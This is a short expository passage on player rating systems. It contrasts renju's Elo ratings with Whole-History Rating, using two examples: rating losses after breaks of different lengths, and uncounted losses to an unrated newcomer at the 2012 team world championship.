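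For most human pools, improving the estimate of a single rating is more useful. RenjuNews' *Whole-History Rating (WHR) and Renju Rating* gives two examples from renju, whose federation uses Elo. A strong player who returns with a bad result loses the same number of points after a break of several years as after a month, although a real decline is more likely after the longer break. At the 2012 team world championship, a player lost two games to a newcomer without an established rating, and the federation's rules left both losses out of the loser's rating. Whole-History Rating takes into account both the length of a break and results against newcomers, while still giving each player a single rating at any given time.
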